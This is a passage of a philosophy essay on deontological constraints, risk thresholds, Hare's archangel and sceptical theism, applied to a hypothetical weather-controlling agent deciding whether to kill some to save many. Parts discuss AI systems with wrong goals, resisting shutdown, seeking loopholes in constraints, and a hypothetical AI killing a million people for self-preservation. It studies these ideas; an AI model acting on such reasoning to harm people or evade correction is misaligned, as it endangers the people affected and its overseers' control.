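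|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One storm | 200 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| All ten as one policy | 2,000 | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the fixed threshold, an agent that decides storm by storm must let every storm through. But if it adopts a policy in the spring of stopping all ten, the policy saves 2,000 people and meets the threshold. Stopping the storms kills the same ten people by the same means whether the agent gives one order or ten. A bystander at a switch can rarely combine ten decisions into one, but an agent that controls the weather could do so whenever a constraint would otherwise stop it.

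Killing one person to save 200 and killing ten to save 2,000 have the same ratio, so the agent gains nothing by bundling its acts. Applying a fixed threshold to each victim separately gives the same result, but only when each death saves a separate group of people. If killing each of the ten saves a different 200 people, none of the killings meets the threshold, even as part of the policy. But suppose one storm threatens 2,000 people, and the agent can only divert it through a valley where ten people live. With no separate groups to count, the agent could credit each death with all 2,000 lives, which meets the threshold, or with 200 each, which is the ratio again. The ratio therefore seems the better rule for an agent that makes many choices, despite its strictness in global emergencies.

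### When no constraint stands in the way

If the valley is empty, diverting the storm breaks no constraint. This doesn't settle whether the agent is required to save the cities or only permitted to.

Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue for a large obligation of this kind. They claim that in a wide class of decisions, we ought to choose from the few options whose expected effects on the very distant future are best. By the distant future they mean everything from perhaps 100 or even 1,000 years from now. If there is a 1% chance that civilization lasts another billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century, the expected number of future people is

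$$0.01\times 10^{7}\ \text{centuries}\times 10^{10}=10^{15}$$

Because so many people could be affected, the options that are best for the distant future will often be best overall. But deontologists deny that we must always do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add a stakes-sensitivity principle: an agent ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious constraint forbids it, and the agent's personal prerogatives are comparatively minor. A prerogative is a permission to favor one's own interests and projects over the general good. Even an absolutist can accept this principle, because it never requires anyone to break a serious constraint.

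In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against an earlier version that lacked these qualifications. According to that version, constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high, so one ought to do whatever is best. His first counterexample is Scanlon's Transmitter Room, where freeing Jones means interrupting a football broadcast. Mogensen assumes that the enjoyment of enough viewers is better than Jones's relief. Adding viewers can then raise the value at stake as high as we like, yet it still seems at least permissible to free Jones.

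Mogensen uses the series of small steps from torture to specks to answer the objection that freeing Jones is the better outcome however many people are watching. The series seems to show that enough small harms are worse than a large one. Mogensen argues that it does not also show that we ought to leave Jones where he is, because "ought to do this rather than that" is not transitive, as "better than" is. For example, you ought to divert a train from five people to one person rather than let it kill the five. You ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone into its path who would survive with terrible injuries. But if the person you could push is the one on the other track, you should not choose diverting the train and killing her over pushing her, because she would rather be injured than dead.

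The newer qualifications do not obviously protect the principle from this case, because the rescuers break no constraint by leaving the broadcast on and their own interests are barely at stake.

In Mogensen's second case, a woman called Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, but if she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be sighted. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go somewhat less well, so waiting would be better. But he thinks it plausible that she need not wait, since neither child could complain of having been made worse off. If so, she may presumably do the same each time she faces such a choice, and may plan to. With enough such choices, the total loss of value can be as large as we like, and she still has no obligation to wait. Attempts to improve the distant future also change who will exist, so they may be good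 without being required.

What holds for single choices does not always hold for a plan made up of them. In Parfit's example, repeatedly trading one person's year of pain for minutes of pain for other people leaves everyone worse off. Hiroko's plan makes nobody worse off, so Mogensen can probably still reason from the single choices to the plan.

The philosopher Richard Chappell defends the qualified principle against Charlotte Unruh, who argues that the duty to help others has limits built into it, rather than being an unlimited duty held back by prerogatives. Chappell imagines someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. It would be indecent to refuse to press it because the rescue would do nothing for music. If a second button would support the arts instead, and only one button can work, some people might think either choice permissible. But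 if the first button would avert a genocide, choosing the arts would again be indecent.

Chappell also doubts that we can separate what we ought to do from what we ought to prefer, as Mogensen's treatment of Jones seems to require. If we should prefer the better outcome, and that is the one in which Jones stays where he is, then the rescuers ought to free him while hoping that they fail. Mogensen could answer that whether we should prefer an outcome also depends on how it comes about. But Chappell seems right about help that requires no sacrifice, which is usually the kind a powerful agent must decide whether to give. Such an agent gives up almost nothing by steering a storm over an empty valley, whereas a person who spends her life improving the distant future gives up a great deal.

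### The Paralysis Argument

If constraints on killing are strong, it may be hard to justify doing anything at all. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, reach this conclusion from premises that most deontologists accept:

1. Almost anything we do can change who is born. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, and a few milliseconds can determine which sperm fertilizes an egg. Everything the new person does is then an effect of the drive.
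2. Over the centuries, these effects will include many deaths and many rescues, and the driver has no reason to expect more of one than of the other.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than the reasons in favor of doing an equal amount of good.
4. There is no matching bonus for doing good ourselves instead of letting it happen.
5. The unforeseeable effects of an act therefore count against it on balance, and they are so numerous that they outweigh the benefits we can foresee.
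6. We should do as little as possible.

The third step rests on cases like Foot's Rescue, in which a driver can reach five drowning people only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think he must not run the person over. Shelly Kagan pointed out that the distinction between doing and allowing harm can't fully explain this, because the driver would also be actively saving five people. To explain it, we also have to say that doing harm counts for more than doing good. For the fourth step, suppose you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. You should clearly let the other person use it, so it can't matter very much whether you do the good yourself.

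Suppose a death we cause counts ten times as much as a life we save. If a drive leads to 100 deaths and prevents 100 others, its indirect effects total 100 − 1,000 = −900, and saving five people on the way would barely change that. MacAskill and Mogensen compare ordinary life to rolling enchanted dice that save someone if the result is below average and kill someone otherwise, which nobody should do for a dollar. They think it is absurd to conclude that we should stay at home, and that deontologists have to give something up.

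They consider six replies:

| Reply | Answer from MacAskill and Mogensen |
|---|---|
| Unforeseeable effects don't matter morally | There is no sensible cutoff for what counts as unforeseeable. A risk small enough to ignore when it threatens one person is not small enough when it threatens a million. |
| We don't do harm when it comes about through other people's free choices | An arms dealer should not sell to a brutal dictator, even if the dictator would otherwise buy elsewhere. |
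| Some link in so long a causal chain probably fails to count as part of doing harm | If you press a button on a box of unknown machinery and it kills someone, you have killed them. |
| The act was not expected to leave anyone worse off | A town may not buy an ambulance that automatically runs over one person to save more, even if everyone is safer on average. |
| Effects on who is born limit how many people we can make worse off | The victims include people who would have existed anyway, and they would not become scarce for hundreds or thousands of years. |
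| Sitting still can also be a way of doing harm | This is true in special cases, such as lying on someone who can't breathe, but staying still normally counts as allowing. |

The answer about the arms dealer is the least convincing. He may be wrong to sell the weapons because he knows what the dictator will do with them, whereas the driver has no idea that a grandson of someone she delayed will cause a crash in 80 years.

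An agent that could foresee such effects would be in the arms dealer's position, because it would know which crash would follow and who would die. It could not plead ignorance or claim that everyone's prospects were as good as before. For such an agent, three of the six replies are weaker than they are for us.

But foresight also undermines the second step. The agent would no longer have to treat deaths and rescues as equally likely, and it could look for acts that save far more people than they kill. With a ratio threshold, it could carry out any act whose effects over the centuries met the ratio. An absolutist agent would have to keep still, because almost any act with effects on that scale would cause some deaths. And keeping still may not be innocent for an agent whose machinery already shapes the weather, since such an agent is more like someone lying on another person's chest than like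 a bystander.

MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to act for the sake of the distant future. The expected good then lies in the long run, as the unforeseen harms do, and can be large enough to balance them. They admit that this is extraordinarily demanding for humans, because every ordinary errand would have to benefit the distant future. It would be much less demanding for an agent that could foresee that future and had effort to spare.

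### Why risk troubles absolutists

Almost every act carries some risk of killing someone, so absolutists have to say how much risk is acceptable. They can't treat a killing as infinitely bad, because then any chance of killing someone would also be infinitely bad, and driving to work would be no better than murder. If they instead give avoiding killing strict priority over everything else, an agent must always minimize the risk, even if that means, as Kagan imagined, huddling in a corner and trying not to breathe too loudly.

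Absolutists could tell agents to ignore small enough probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows a problem with this, using the example of two commanders who each want to test a missile. Boris's missile has a 0.004 chance of hitting a building with 100 people in it. Doris's has a 0.002 chance of hitting a building with 99 people and a 0.002 chance of hitting one with 101. If they ignore probabilities below 0.003, Boris must not fire but Doris may, although the danger is the same.

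Another approach puts a ceiling on the total weight that good consequences can have. Barrington objects that the ceiling also shrinks differences that should matter. In one of his cases, a charity president will save five million people by going to work, and would save one more by taking a slightly more expensive car. If the value of saving lives is already close to its ceiling, saving that one more person counts for less than the extra dollar the car costs.

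Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, has two stages. The agent first gives each act an expected "duty value", which measures how well the act respects its duties, and discards every act that scores too low. It then chooses the remaining act with the greatest expected value, where possible killings still count as bad outcomes. In Barrington's example, a killing has a duty value of −10 million and the cutoff is −1,000. If an act has a probability $p$ of killing $n$ people, it survives the filter when

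$$p\,n\times 10{,}000{,}000\le 1{,}000$$

The agent may therefore take up to a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing one person, or a 1 in 20,000 risk of killing two. No benefit can justify a greater risk. If some duties take priority over others, the agent filters its options several times, starting with the highest-priority duties.

Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, suggests that constraints forbid us to set our will against a basic good such as an innocent person's life. This could explain why an absolute prohibition on acts that are certain to kill would still allow acts with a small chance of killing. Someone who knows that an act will kill sets their will against a life, while someone who takes a remote risk does not. The account is plausible for these two extremes, but it doesn't settle where the cutoff between them should be.

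Filtered Maximization can also, strangely, require you to do something when you are uncertain that it would forbid if you knew the facts. Suppose a revolver has 100 chambers, one of them loaded, and a one-in-100 chance of killing someone is acceptable. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but many people will die if you don't pull it. If an empty chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nothing will happen if you don't. You would have to refuse if you knew the chamber was loaded, because you would certainly kill her, and also if you knew it was empty, because you would have no reason to frighten her. Yet if you don't know, you should pull the trigger. Barrington thinks absolutists can perhaps accept this, since only someone who is uncertain has both an acceptable risk and a reason to take it.

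He finds another result harder to defend. If 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, you may not pull the trigger. But you may toss 14 coins and pull it only if they all come up heads, because the chance of killing Amber is then about one in 16,500. It's hard to see how tossing coins could make it acceptable to fire an almost fully loaded gun at her.

Bundling causes trouble here too, because an agent can replace one certain killing with 20,000 acts that each carry a one-in-20,000 risk of death, and each act will pass the filter. The weather agent could do this unintentionally, since 20,000 storms with that risk would kill one person on average. In a later paper, Barrington suggests making the limit stricter for an agent that has already taken risks. But if the agent had a single allowance of one in 10,000 for its whole existence, two storms would use it up, and it would face Kagan's problem again.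 An agent that acts on this scale seems to need either a limit that permits many deaths in the long run or one that soon stops it from acting.

### Absolute constraints for artificial agents

An absolute constraint might be useful even if absolutism is false. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for building such constraints into advanced AI systems, whose goals may differ from those their makers intended.

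His first reason is that a constraint would work as a failsafe. Suppose a system concludes that it should kill millions of people. Either this is what we would want, or the system has the wrong goals. If we would have put the chance of the first at one in a million beforehand, and the second at one in 1,000, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that its goals are wrong. So when a ban on mass killing stops such a system, it will almost always be preventing a mistake.

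The second reason applies to systems that are right about what is valuable. A system might correctly conclude that Shulman and Bostrom's digital super-beneficiaries would make better use of the Earth than we do. We could try to train it to believe that humans are worth more, but Barrington thinks that this false belief would lead the system to others. For example, it might infer that human DNA matters and replace us with unfeeling creatures that have it. A constraint would let the system keep its true belief and still leave us alone.

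Constraints might also make it safer for a system to keep learning after its release, because it would not try disastrous acts to see what happened. They might make the system easier to correct, too. A system that only maximizes value has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whereas one with a duty not to interfere could let them do so even if it preferred to stay on.

All this depends on choosing the right prohibitions. A system forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves, and Barrington accepts that a system would look for such loopholes. Training would also be awkward, because trainers would have to penalize the system for prescribing a painkiller that cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovered. An alternative is to train one module to propose acts and another to veto those that are too risky.

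Barrington models the constraint in this paper by rounding an act's expected duty value, so that a small enough risk counts as zero. The system would therefore make the same odd choice about the revolver. He doubts this would teach it to abandon its constraints, because its training would reward respecting them as well as producing good outcomes.

The failsafe argument seems the strongest of the four, since it doesn't require anyone to settle whether killing is ever justified. Its drawback is that the constraint also holds in the rare case where the system is right.

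### The storm that would kill 2,000

In version B, the storm will kill 2,000 people unless the agent diverts it, which will kill one person. If redirecting an existing threat breaks no serious constraint, even an absolutist can allow the diversion. The stakes-sensitivity principle may then require it, because the agent gives up almost nothing by diverting the storm.

Suppose instead that the agent can save the cities only by raising a second storm over the valley, and that this counts as killing. An absolutist agent must let the 2,000 die. The agent may raise the storm if the threshold is 1,000 people saved, or 1,000 saved for each person killed. If 12 people live in the valley, the fixed threshold still permits the storm, but the ratio forbids it because only about 167 people are saved for each one killed.

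The person may also be away from home. By Barrington's example figures, an absolutist agent may raise the storm if the chance that she is there is no more than one in 10,000. At one in 5,000 it may not, even with two billion lives at stake. Deciding by coin toss would halve the risk and bring it back within the limit, but the agent would then abandon the cities half the time. An agent within the limit also has a reason not to check whether she is at home, because if it found her there, it would have to let the 2,000 die.

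## Whether superior knowledge permits more harm

A human official who killed one person to save 2,000 could be wrong about the forecast, the alternatives or his own motives. Perhaps we need rules against killing only because we make such mistakes. If so, an agent that never made them would not need the rules, and could kill whenever doing so would produce more good than harm overall. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held a similar view.

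### The archangel and the prole

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, imagines two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, he sees at once what each possible action would lead to, and he decides by reason alone. The prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, cannot reason about moral questions. He lives by simple principles, such as "tell the truth", picked up from other people. Hare thinks each of us is part archangel and part prole.

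Hare calls the prole's kind of thinking intuitive and the archangel's critical. Intuitive thinking fails when two principles conflict. In his example, he has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river when a lifelong friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for one afternoon and wants to see the colleges. Under one principle he should keep the promise, and under another he should not disappoint the friend. Critical thinking settles such conflicts and determines which simple principles people should learn.

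The archangel's method starts from a claim about the word "ought". Hare holds that if I say someone ought to do something, I prescribe it for every exactly similar situation, including those in which I am one of the other people involved. LeBon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, breaks down the rest of the argument. In condensed form, it runs:

1. The archangel knows how strongly each affected person wants the act done or not done.
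2. He knows that in that person's position, with that person's preferences, he would want the same thing just as strongly.
3. He can only know this if he now wants, just as strongly, that it should happen if he were in that position.
4. Since his judgment must hold whichever position he occupies, he has to turn these hypothetical wishes into actual ones.
5. He then has a preference to match each affected person's, and he prescribes whatever he prefers on balance.

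If $L_j$ is the strength of person $j$'s preference for an act, and is negative when that person is against it, the archangel chooses the act with the largest total:

$$\sum_j L_j$$

Suppose the friend and his wife each want the tour with a strength of 5, two children each want the picnic with a strength of 4, and Hare doesn't mind either way. The archangel would show the friend around, because the preferences for the tour total 10 and those for the picnic total 8.

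For the storm, this is the simple sum again, with preferences in place of harms and every significance weight set at 1. The sum counts nothing against killing in itself.

The result also depends on which preferences the archangel takes on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare was inclined to count them all, including "external" preferences about things that may never affect the people who have them, such as their neighbors' diets. If millions of people in the cities would slightly prefer the valley to be uninhabited, their preference would then count against the woman who lives there. Hare also took up Richard Brandt's idea that the preferences that matter are those people would have after full exposure to logic and the facts. According to the entry, this leaves indefinite scope for paternalism. An agent that knew far more than the woman could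 overrule her on the ground that she would want something else if she knew what it knows, as Conitzer's Council tried to do with the ants.

### Why Hare tells humans to follow rules

Hare does not recommend that people imitate the archangel. Principles have to be simple enough to learn and general enough to cover new situations. Someone who decided every question from scratch would be like a driver who had forgotten how to drive and had to work out at each moment what to do with the steering wheel. People are also short of time, and they tend to "cook" their reasoning in their own favor. They can easily persuade themselves, for example, that a lie that gets them out of trouble does great good and little harm to others.

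He therefore thinks we should bring children up to feel bad about breaking good rules, even when breaking them is right. In one of his examples, he is smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage, and the guards ask what is in the trunk. He is sure he ought to lie, but he would feel guilty about it, and he says he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

This gives Hare an answer to the standard cases against utilitarianism, such as the sheriff who hangs an innocent man, knowing that nobody will ever find out. We recoil from the hanging because we have learned rules that work well in ordinary life, and a very unusual case is no reason to give them up. Similarly, it is rational to wear a seat belt if it makes injury less likely in 95% of severe collisions and more likely in 5%.

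But the seat belt argument works only for a driver who can't tell which kind of collision is coming. Suppose an agent breaks a rule whenever it judges that it is facing a real exception. If it recognizes a share $d$ of the real exceptions and mistakes a share $f$ of the ordinary cases for exceptions, it goes wrong in this share of all cases:

$$0.95f+0.05(1-d)$$

Someone who always follows the rule is wrong in the 5% of cases that are exceptions. An agent that recognizes 90% of the exceptions but misjudges one in ten ordinary cases is wrong 10% of the time, so it would do better to follow the rule. It would do better to trust its own judgment if it misjudged only one in 100 ordinary cases, because it would then be wrong about 1.5% of the time.

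The rarer justified killings are, the more accurate an agent must be to do better than a flat ban, and the required accuracy rises quickly. If one proposed killing in 10,000 is justified, the agent must misjudge fewer than about one in 10,000 of the others, even if it never misses a justified one and a wrongful killing is no worse than a wrongful failure to kill. An agent could know far more than any human and still fall short. It would also have to know how accurate it was. Hare warns that people who overrate themselves may end up as fallen archangels, and this seems just as likely for a being with good reason to think highly of itself.

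If an agent does meet the standard, Hare has no objection left. The sheriff's case is bizarre because no sheriff could know that the truth would stay hidden, but the weather agent might know such things every day.

### Whether the rules are only aids

Thomas Nagel reviewed Hare's later book *Moral Thinking* (1981) in the London Review of Books and accepted much of it. He thought it very unlikely that Hare's utilitarianism would justify obvious atrocities in practice, and he agreed that an overwhelming revulsion against torture is better than a readiness to consider it case by case. But he doubted that usefulness explains why we should not betray people. If I refuse to betray someone who has trusted me, my reason seems to come from that person's trust rather than from the benefits of a society in which people are inflexible about betrayal, and an archangel would have the same reason.

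One way to test Hare's view is to ask whether the prohibition still holds for an agent without human limitations. Suppose the surgeon in Transplant is an archangel who knows that all five operations will succeed, that nobody will find out, and that no one's trust in hospitals will suffer. None of the practical arguments for the prohibition applies any longer, yet most people would probably still condemn the killing.

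Hare can reply that his theory predicts this reaction. He replies the same way to a case from Bernard Williams, in which a man called Pedro is about to shoot twenty innocent prisoners and a visitor can save nineteen by shooting one himself. Hare says that "of course we all have qualms", since we were rightly brought up to condemn killing the innocent. He adds that even Williams seems to consider that shooting the one might be right.

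This reply is too broad because it could explain away any moral conviction, including the conviction that everyone's preferences count equally. Hare says that equal counting is different because it follows from the logic of "ought". Nagel denies this. A libertarian thinks it wrong to tax him to support single mothers, and would think it equally wrong if he were a single mother. A socialist wants to tax the rich, whoever they turn out to be. Both prescribe universally and speak correct English, so their disagreement is moral. Nagel concludes that Hare has "smuggled a moral intuition into his analysis of moral language".

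Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, identifies two intuitions: that no individual's good matters more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that there are no other basic ethical considerations. The legal philosopher Stephen Munzer doubts that Hare's starting point is safer than those of Hare's opponents. In *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy* (1984), he argues that linguistic intuitions are less secure than Hare supposes, and that some moral intuitions are more secure, once we have filtered out bias and factual error.

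These critics seem to be right, and Williams's second intuition matters most to the person in the valley. The archangel knows everything that would result from killing her, but it doesn't follow that consequences are the only thing to consider.

A rule against harming can protect people from the mistakes of whoever might harm them, and it can also express their claim against being harmed at all. Better knowledge makes only the protection from mistakes unnecessary. A surgeon may cut open a choking man's throat to let him breathe, but a passer-by with a penknife should not, only because he would probably get it wrong. Superior knowledge does permit more harm in cases like this. But in Transplant, where a surgeon would kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, the patient can object even if the operation is certain to succeed.

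### What impartiality asks of the archangel

Nagel also complains that Hare's theory is more impartial than ordinary morality. *R.M. Hare*, an online profile, describes the archangel as partial neither to himself nor to his friends and family. Most people think they may give their own concerns extra weight. Hare allows for this by fitting everyday principles to what people can manage. He says that his own principles might be much more exacting if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa, and that there is no point in demanding sacrifices that people will refuse to make.

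Nagel thinks Hare lets our natural selfishness limit what morality demands. Stricter principles would do more good if people accepted them, so by utilitarian standards Hare's principles often permit people to do wrong. Hare's answer sensibly explains what to teach, but it doesn't show that our partiality is justified. Nor would it help the archangel, who has no selfishness to accommodate. On Hare's theory, then, superior knowledge brings heavier duties. The archangel may kill a stranger when that does the most good overall, but he must also give up anything of his own when that does the most good, and he may not spare the valley just because a friend lives there.

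### Living at two levels

Williams also doubted that anyone could hold Hare's theory and live by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that our moral responses are "a way of seeing the situation", so someone who sees a lie as a betrayal can't at the same time see their reluctance to tell it as a useful device for satisfying preferences. Hare answered that a general in battle can think at once about tactical details, the overall aim of victory and the principles he learned in training.

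According to the encyclopedia, this is convincing for rules of thumb, which a commander drops as soon as they stop helping. But Hare insisted that moral principles are not rules of thumb, because we feel compunction when we break them. It is harder to explain how someone could feel compunction about breaking a principle they believe has no authority except its usefulness.

McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that simple rules conflict so often that people would need critical thinking all the time, and that children would then grow up with two clashing sets of standards. McDonough also quotes a 1988 reply in which Hare says that real decisions under uncertainty should normally be intuitive and that the archangel is only a "device for studying critical thinking".

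An actual archangel would escape these problems because he thinks at only one level, but the people around him would not. He would have good reason to teach them that killing the innocent is always wrong, while remaining ready to kill the innocent himself. Williams describes an aspiration, which he traces to the Enlightenment, that a society's ethical institutions should not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. The archangel could satisfy this aspiration by telling people that the rule applied to them but not to him. They might then follow the rule less firmly, and they would have good reason to fear him.

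### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right or wrong is to say how an ideal observer with a superhuman mind would react to it. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact and is "omnipercipient", which roughly means that it can imagine everything as vividly as if it were perceiving it. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth limited its knowledge to nonmoral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already had to know what was right.

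Hare's archangel and Firth's observer are both fully informed and impartial. But the archangel takes on everyone's preferences and acts on the balance, while the observer only reacts, and its definition doesn't require it to react like a utilitarian. An otherwise normal being might learn every fact about Transplant and still be appalled by the surgeon. If so, full knowledge and impartiality do not by themselves lead to Hare's conclusion.

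Firth's ideal observer has no power over anyone. Its reactions are supposed to set a standard for judging acts, whoever performs them. A real agent that claimed to be close to ideal would still have to show that its reactions were the right ones. That would be hard to show if, as a common objection to Firth holds, we can hardly imagine what an all-knowing being would feel about anything.

### Corrupted hardware

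Yudkowsky used evolutionary psychology to reach a position much like Hare's. In his 2008 post *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that humans may have evolved to believe that they seek power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. A young revolutionary sincerely thinks he would rule better than the corrupt old chief, but once in power he serves himself, as his ancestors did. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

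If someone's judgment is biased, the fact that seizing power seems best to them is weak evidence that it is. Telling people to seize power only when it would really help doesn't work, because each of them will believe that it would. Yudkowsky's remedy is an absurd-sounding rule that people who care about the tribe must not cheat their way into power even when the tribe would gain from it. He thinks the same holds for murder. The rule still rests on consequences, because a consequentialist would adopt it on learning that her own judgment was biased.

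He then imagines how a person might answer a philosopher who asks whether to push someone in front of a train to save five others. The philosopher stipulates that the push will certainly work and that there is no other way to save them. The person replies that a human being can never be that certain. He accepts that killing the one would be right among artificial minds that power does not corrupt, but refuses to extend that answer to himself.

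Yudkowsky admits that this reply "seems like a dodge". We sometimes have to make such choices, and every legal system in effect decides how many innocent people it will jail to catch the guilty. He is right not to rely on the reply. It is good advice for someone standing on a bridge, but the philosopher asked whether the push would be wrong if the facts were as described, and Yudkowsky concedes that for some minds it would not be.

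He accepts the consequence for artificial minds. He would expect a decent superintelligence to find a better third option. But if there were only two, and it judged that sacrificing one person to save five was wiser even after allowing for the effect on people who heard about it, he would not be alarmed. He thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific biological adaptation that would not appear by itself in a well-designed machine. He adds that minds that overestimated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

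One reader of the post objected that corrupted humans would program such a mind and could hardly check all of its code. Another replied that programmers are unlikely to give it a lust for power on purpose, though they might give it something similar by accident. Even an accident seems worrying, because programmers would be least likely to test for a bias that they share and do not notice.

Phil Goetz asked whether corruption needs an evolutionary history. An agent that would benefit from corrupt behavior may work this out in a millisecond. Someone else imagined an AI that believes it is humanity's only protection against worse AIs. It might kill a million people to protect itself, with no craving for power, because its survival really would seem to matter more than theirs. People outside could not easily tell its reasoning from the revolutionary's.

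Goetz also complained that Yudkowsky blames human bias for everything and neglects how unpredictable outcomes are. An unbiased mind can still be wrong, because the storm may turn on its own or a better forecast may come in an hour later. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports at most the conclusion that our reasons for distrusting ourselves would not apply to a mind that was free of our biases and could predict well enough. The victims of such a mind might still have reasons to object.

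### When the reasons are beyond us

The weaker being faces a different question. The woman in the valley sees a storm turn towards her and knows that an agent controls the weather. If she can think of no good reason for the agent to kill her, should she conclude that it has none?

Philosophers of religion have argued about this question since 1979, when William Rowe described a fawn that is trapped in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies. Rowe could see no greater good that required the fawn's suffering. He took this as evidence that there was no such good, and therefore that no all-powerful and wholly good God exists. Sceptical theists reply that if God exists, God knows vastly more than we do, so we should not expect to see God's reasons.

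Stephen Wykstra developed this reply in 1984, arguing that failing to see something is evidence of its absence only if we would probably have seen it had it been there. If you look around a room and see no elephant, you can conclude that there isn't one, but you can conclude little about whether there are fleas. Wykstra compared us to a one-month-old baby, who cannot grasp most of its parents' reasons for the pains they allow.

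The point is easy to put into numbers. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a harm has a justifying reason and that it doesn't, and let $s$ be the chance that we would see the reason if there were one. If we look and see nothing, the probability that there is a reason becomes

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a harm has a justifying reason, and then we look for one and see none. If we had a 90% chance of seeing such a reason, the probability that it exists falls to about 9%. If we had only a 1% chance of seeing it, the probability stays close to 50%. Many unexplained harms ought to be stronger evidence than one. If each of a thousand harms had a reason, and we had an independent 1% chance of seeing each, the chance of seeing none would be only about one in 23,000. But the chances are not independent if a single limit of our minds hides all the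 reasons from us, as a baby's limited understanding hides the reasons for what is done to it.

Critics object that this way of thinking would ruin our own moral judgment. If any horror may serve a good that we can't see, then so may the drowning of a child in front of me, and perhaps I should let her drown. Sceptical theists can answer that we should act on the reasons we know about, since unknown goods are as likely to count for an act as against it. This answer is fair, and resembles what MacAskill and Mogensen say about the unforeseeable effects of a drive to the supermarket. But it also implies that the woman's neighbors in the valley should try to stop the agent from killing her, even if it may have an excellent reason that they can't see.

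Another objection is that any tyrant could use the same defense by saying that his subjects don't understand affairs of state. The formula shows why this gives him little help. When $s$ is small, people who see no reason for what he does go on believing roughly what they believed before, so someone who already thought him a thug has no cause to think better of him. The danger is to those who already trust him, because nothing he does to them will count as evidence that they are wrong.

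Subjects need evidence of a ruler's wisdom and goodness that doesn't come from the harms they cannot explain. A baby gets such evidence when its parents feed it and stay with it while it is ill. An agent that controls the weather could publish forecasts that people can check, and explain why it diverted a storm when people could understand the reason. This would show that it predicts well, but it would be weaker evidence of goodness, since a clever tyrant would do the same.

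### Having a reason and giving one

Even if the agent has a good reason to kill the woman in the valley, it may be unable to justify itself to her. The parent analogy can obscure this, because good parents usually hurt a baby for the baby's own sake, and they can explain when the child is older. The woman would die for the sake of other people, and nobody could explain it to her afterwards. Rowe pointed out that loving parents also comfort a child whose suffering they have to allow.

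Even if she knows about the 2,000 people in the cities and understands the reason perfectly, she may still not accept it and ask why she should be the one to die. Scanlon's theory requires an answer that she could not reasonably reject, while Hare's requires only that the archangel be able to accept the killing whichever role he would occupy. He can accept it because he gives her role the same weight as each of the other 2,000. But she has only one life, and it isn't obviously unreasonable for her to care about it more than he does. If the agent's reason is also too complex for her to follow, she can't tell whether she would have grounds to reject it.

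R. M. Hare spent three years of the Second World War as a prisoner of the Japanese and worked on the Burma–Thailand railway. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines an interpreter in a prison camp who tries to persuade the commander not to send sick men out to work on the line. The interpreter can only show the commander what he is choosing, and must then leave him to choose. The commander presumably has a reason, since his army wants the railway. But he could know everything about the railway and the war and still have no justification that the sick men would be bound to accept.

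## Whether a creator or benefactor may harm those it sustains

Some philosophers think that creating or caring for someone gives an agent some right to make that person suffer for other people's good. They have mostly developed this view in theodicies, which are accounts of why a good and all-powerful God would permit evil. A god might have created the woman in the valley, and a government might have schooled her and kept her safe. But the agent that controls the weather did not create her, and nothing so far suggests that she owes it anything.

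### Ivan Karamazov's refusal

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan tells his religious brother Alyosha about adults who were cruel to children. In one story, a general has his hunting dogs tear a child apart. Ivan asks whether Alyosha would agree to build a world in which everyone is happy in the end if he first had "to torture to death only one tiny creature". Ivan rejects such a world, even if the child, the child's mother and the general would one day embrace in it.

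Tracy (1992), in *Victimization and the Problem of Evil*, interprets Ivan's premise as a deontological constraint. Sacrificing an innocent person against their will wrongs that person, and no resulting good can justify it. In effect, Ivan holds God to the Pauline Principle, so he can admit that the final harmony would be worth far more than the suffering it required.

Ivan doesn't make clear whether God uses the child's death as a means or only has to permit it. Many theodicies depend on that difference. They hold that God permits cruelty because people could not otherwise be free to choose between good and evil, so the general's crime is a side effect of a valuable freedom. But as Tracy points out, the child dies before having much chance to use that freedom, and other people benefit. Alvin Plantinga, who developed the best-known defense of this kind, suggested that disease and disaster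 might be the work of fallen angels, which would mean that human children also suffer so that angels can be free.

### Swinburne on the rights of benefactors

The philosopher Richard Swinburne agrees with Ivan that a good result is not enough. Reitan (2014), in *A Deontological Theodicy?*, quotes the conditions that Swinburne set out in 1998. A perfectly good being will permit a moral evil that it could prevent only if:

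1. it has the right to permit the evil;
2. permitting that evil, or one at least as bad, is the only morally permissible way to make some good possible;
3. it does everything else it can to bring about that good; and
4. given that it does, the expected value of permitting the evil is positive.

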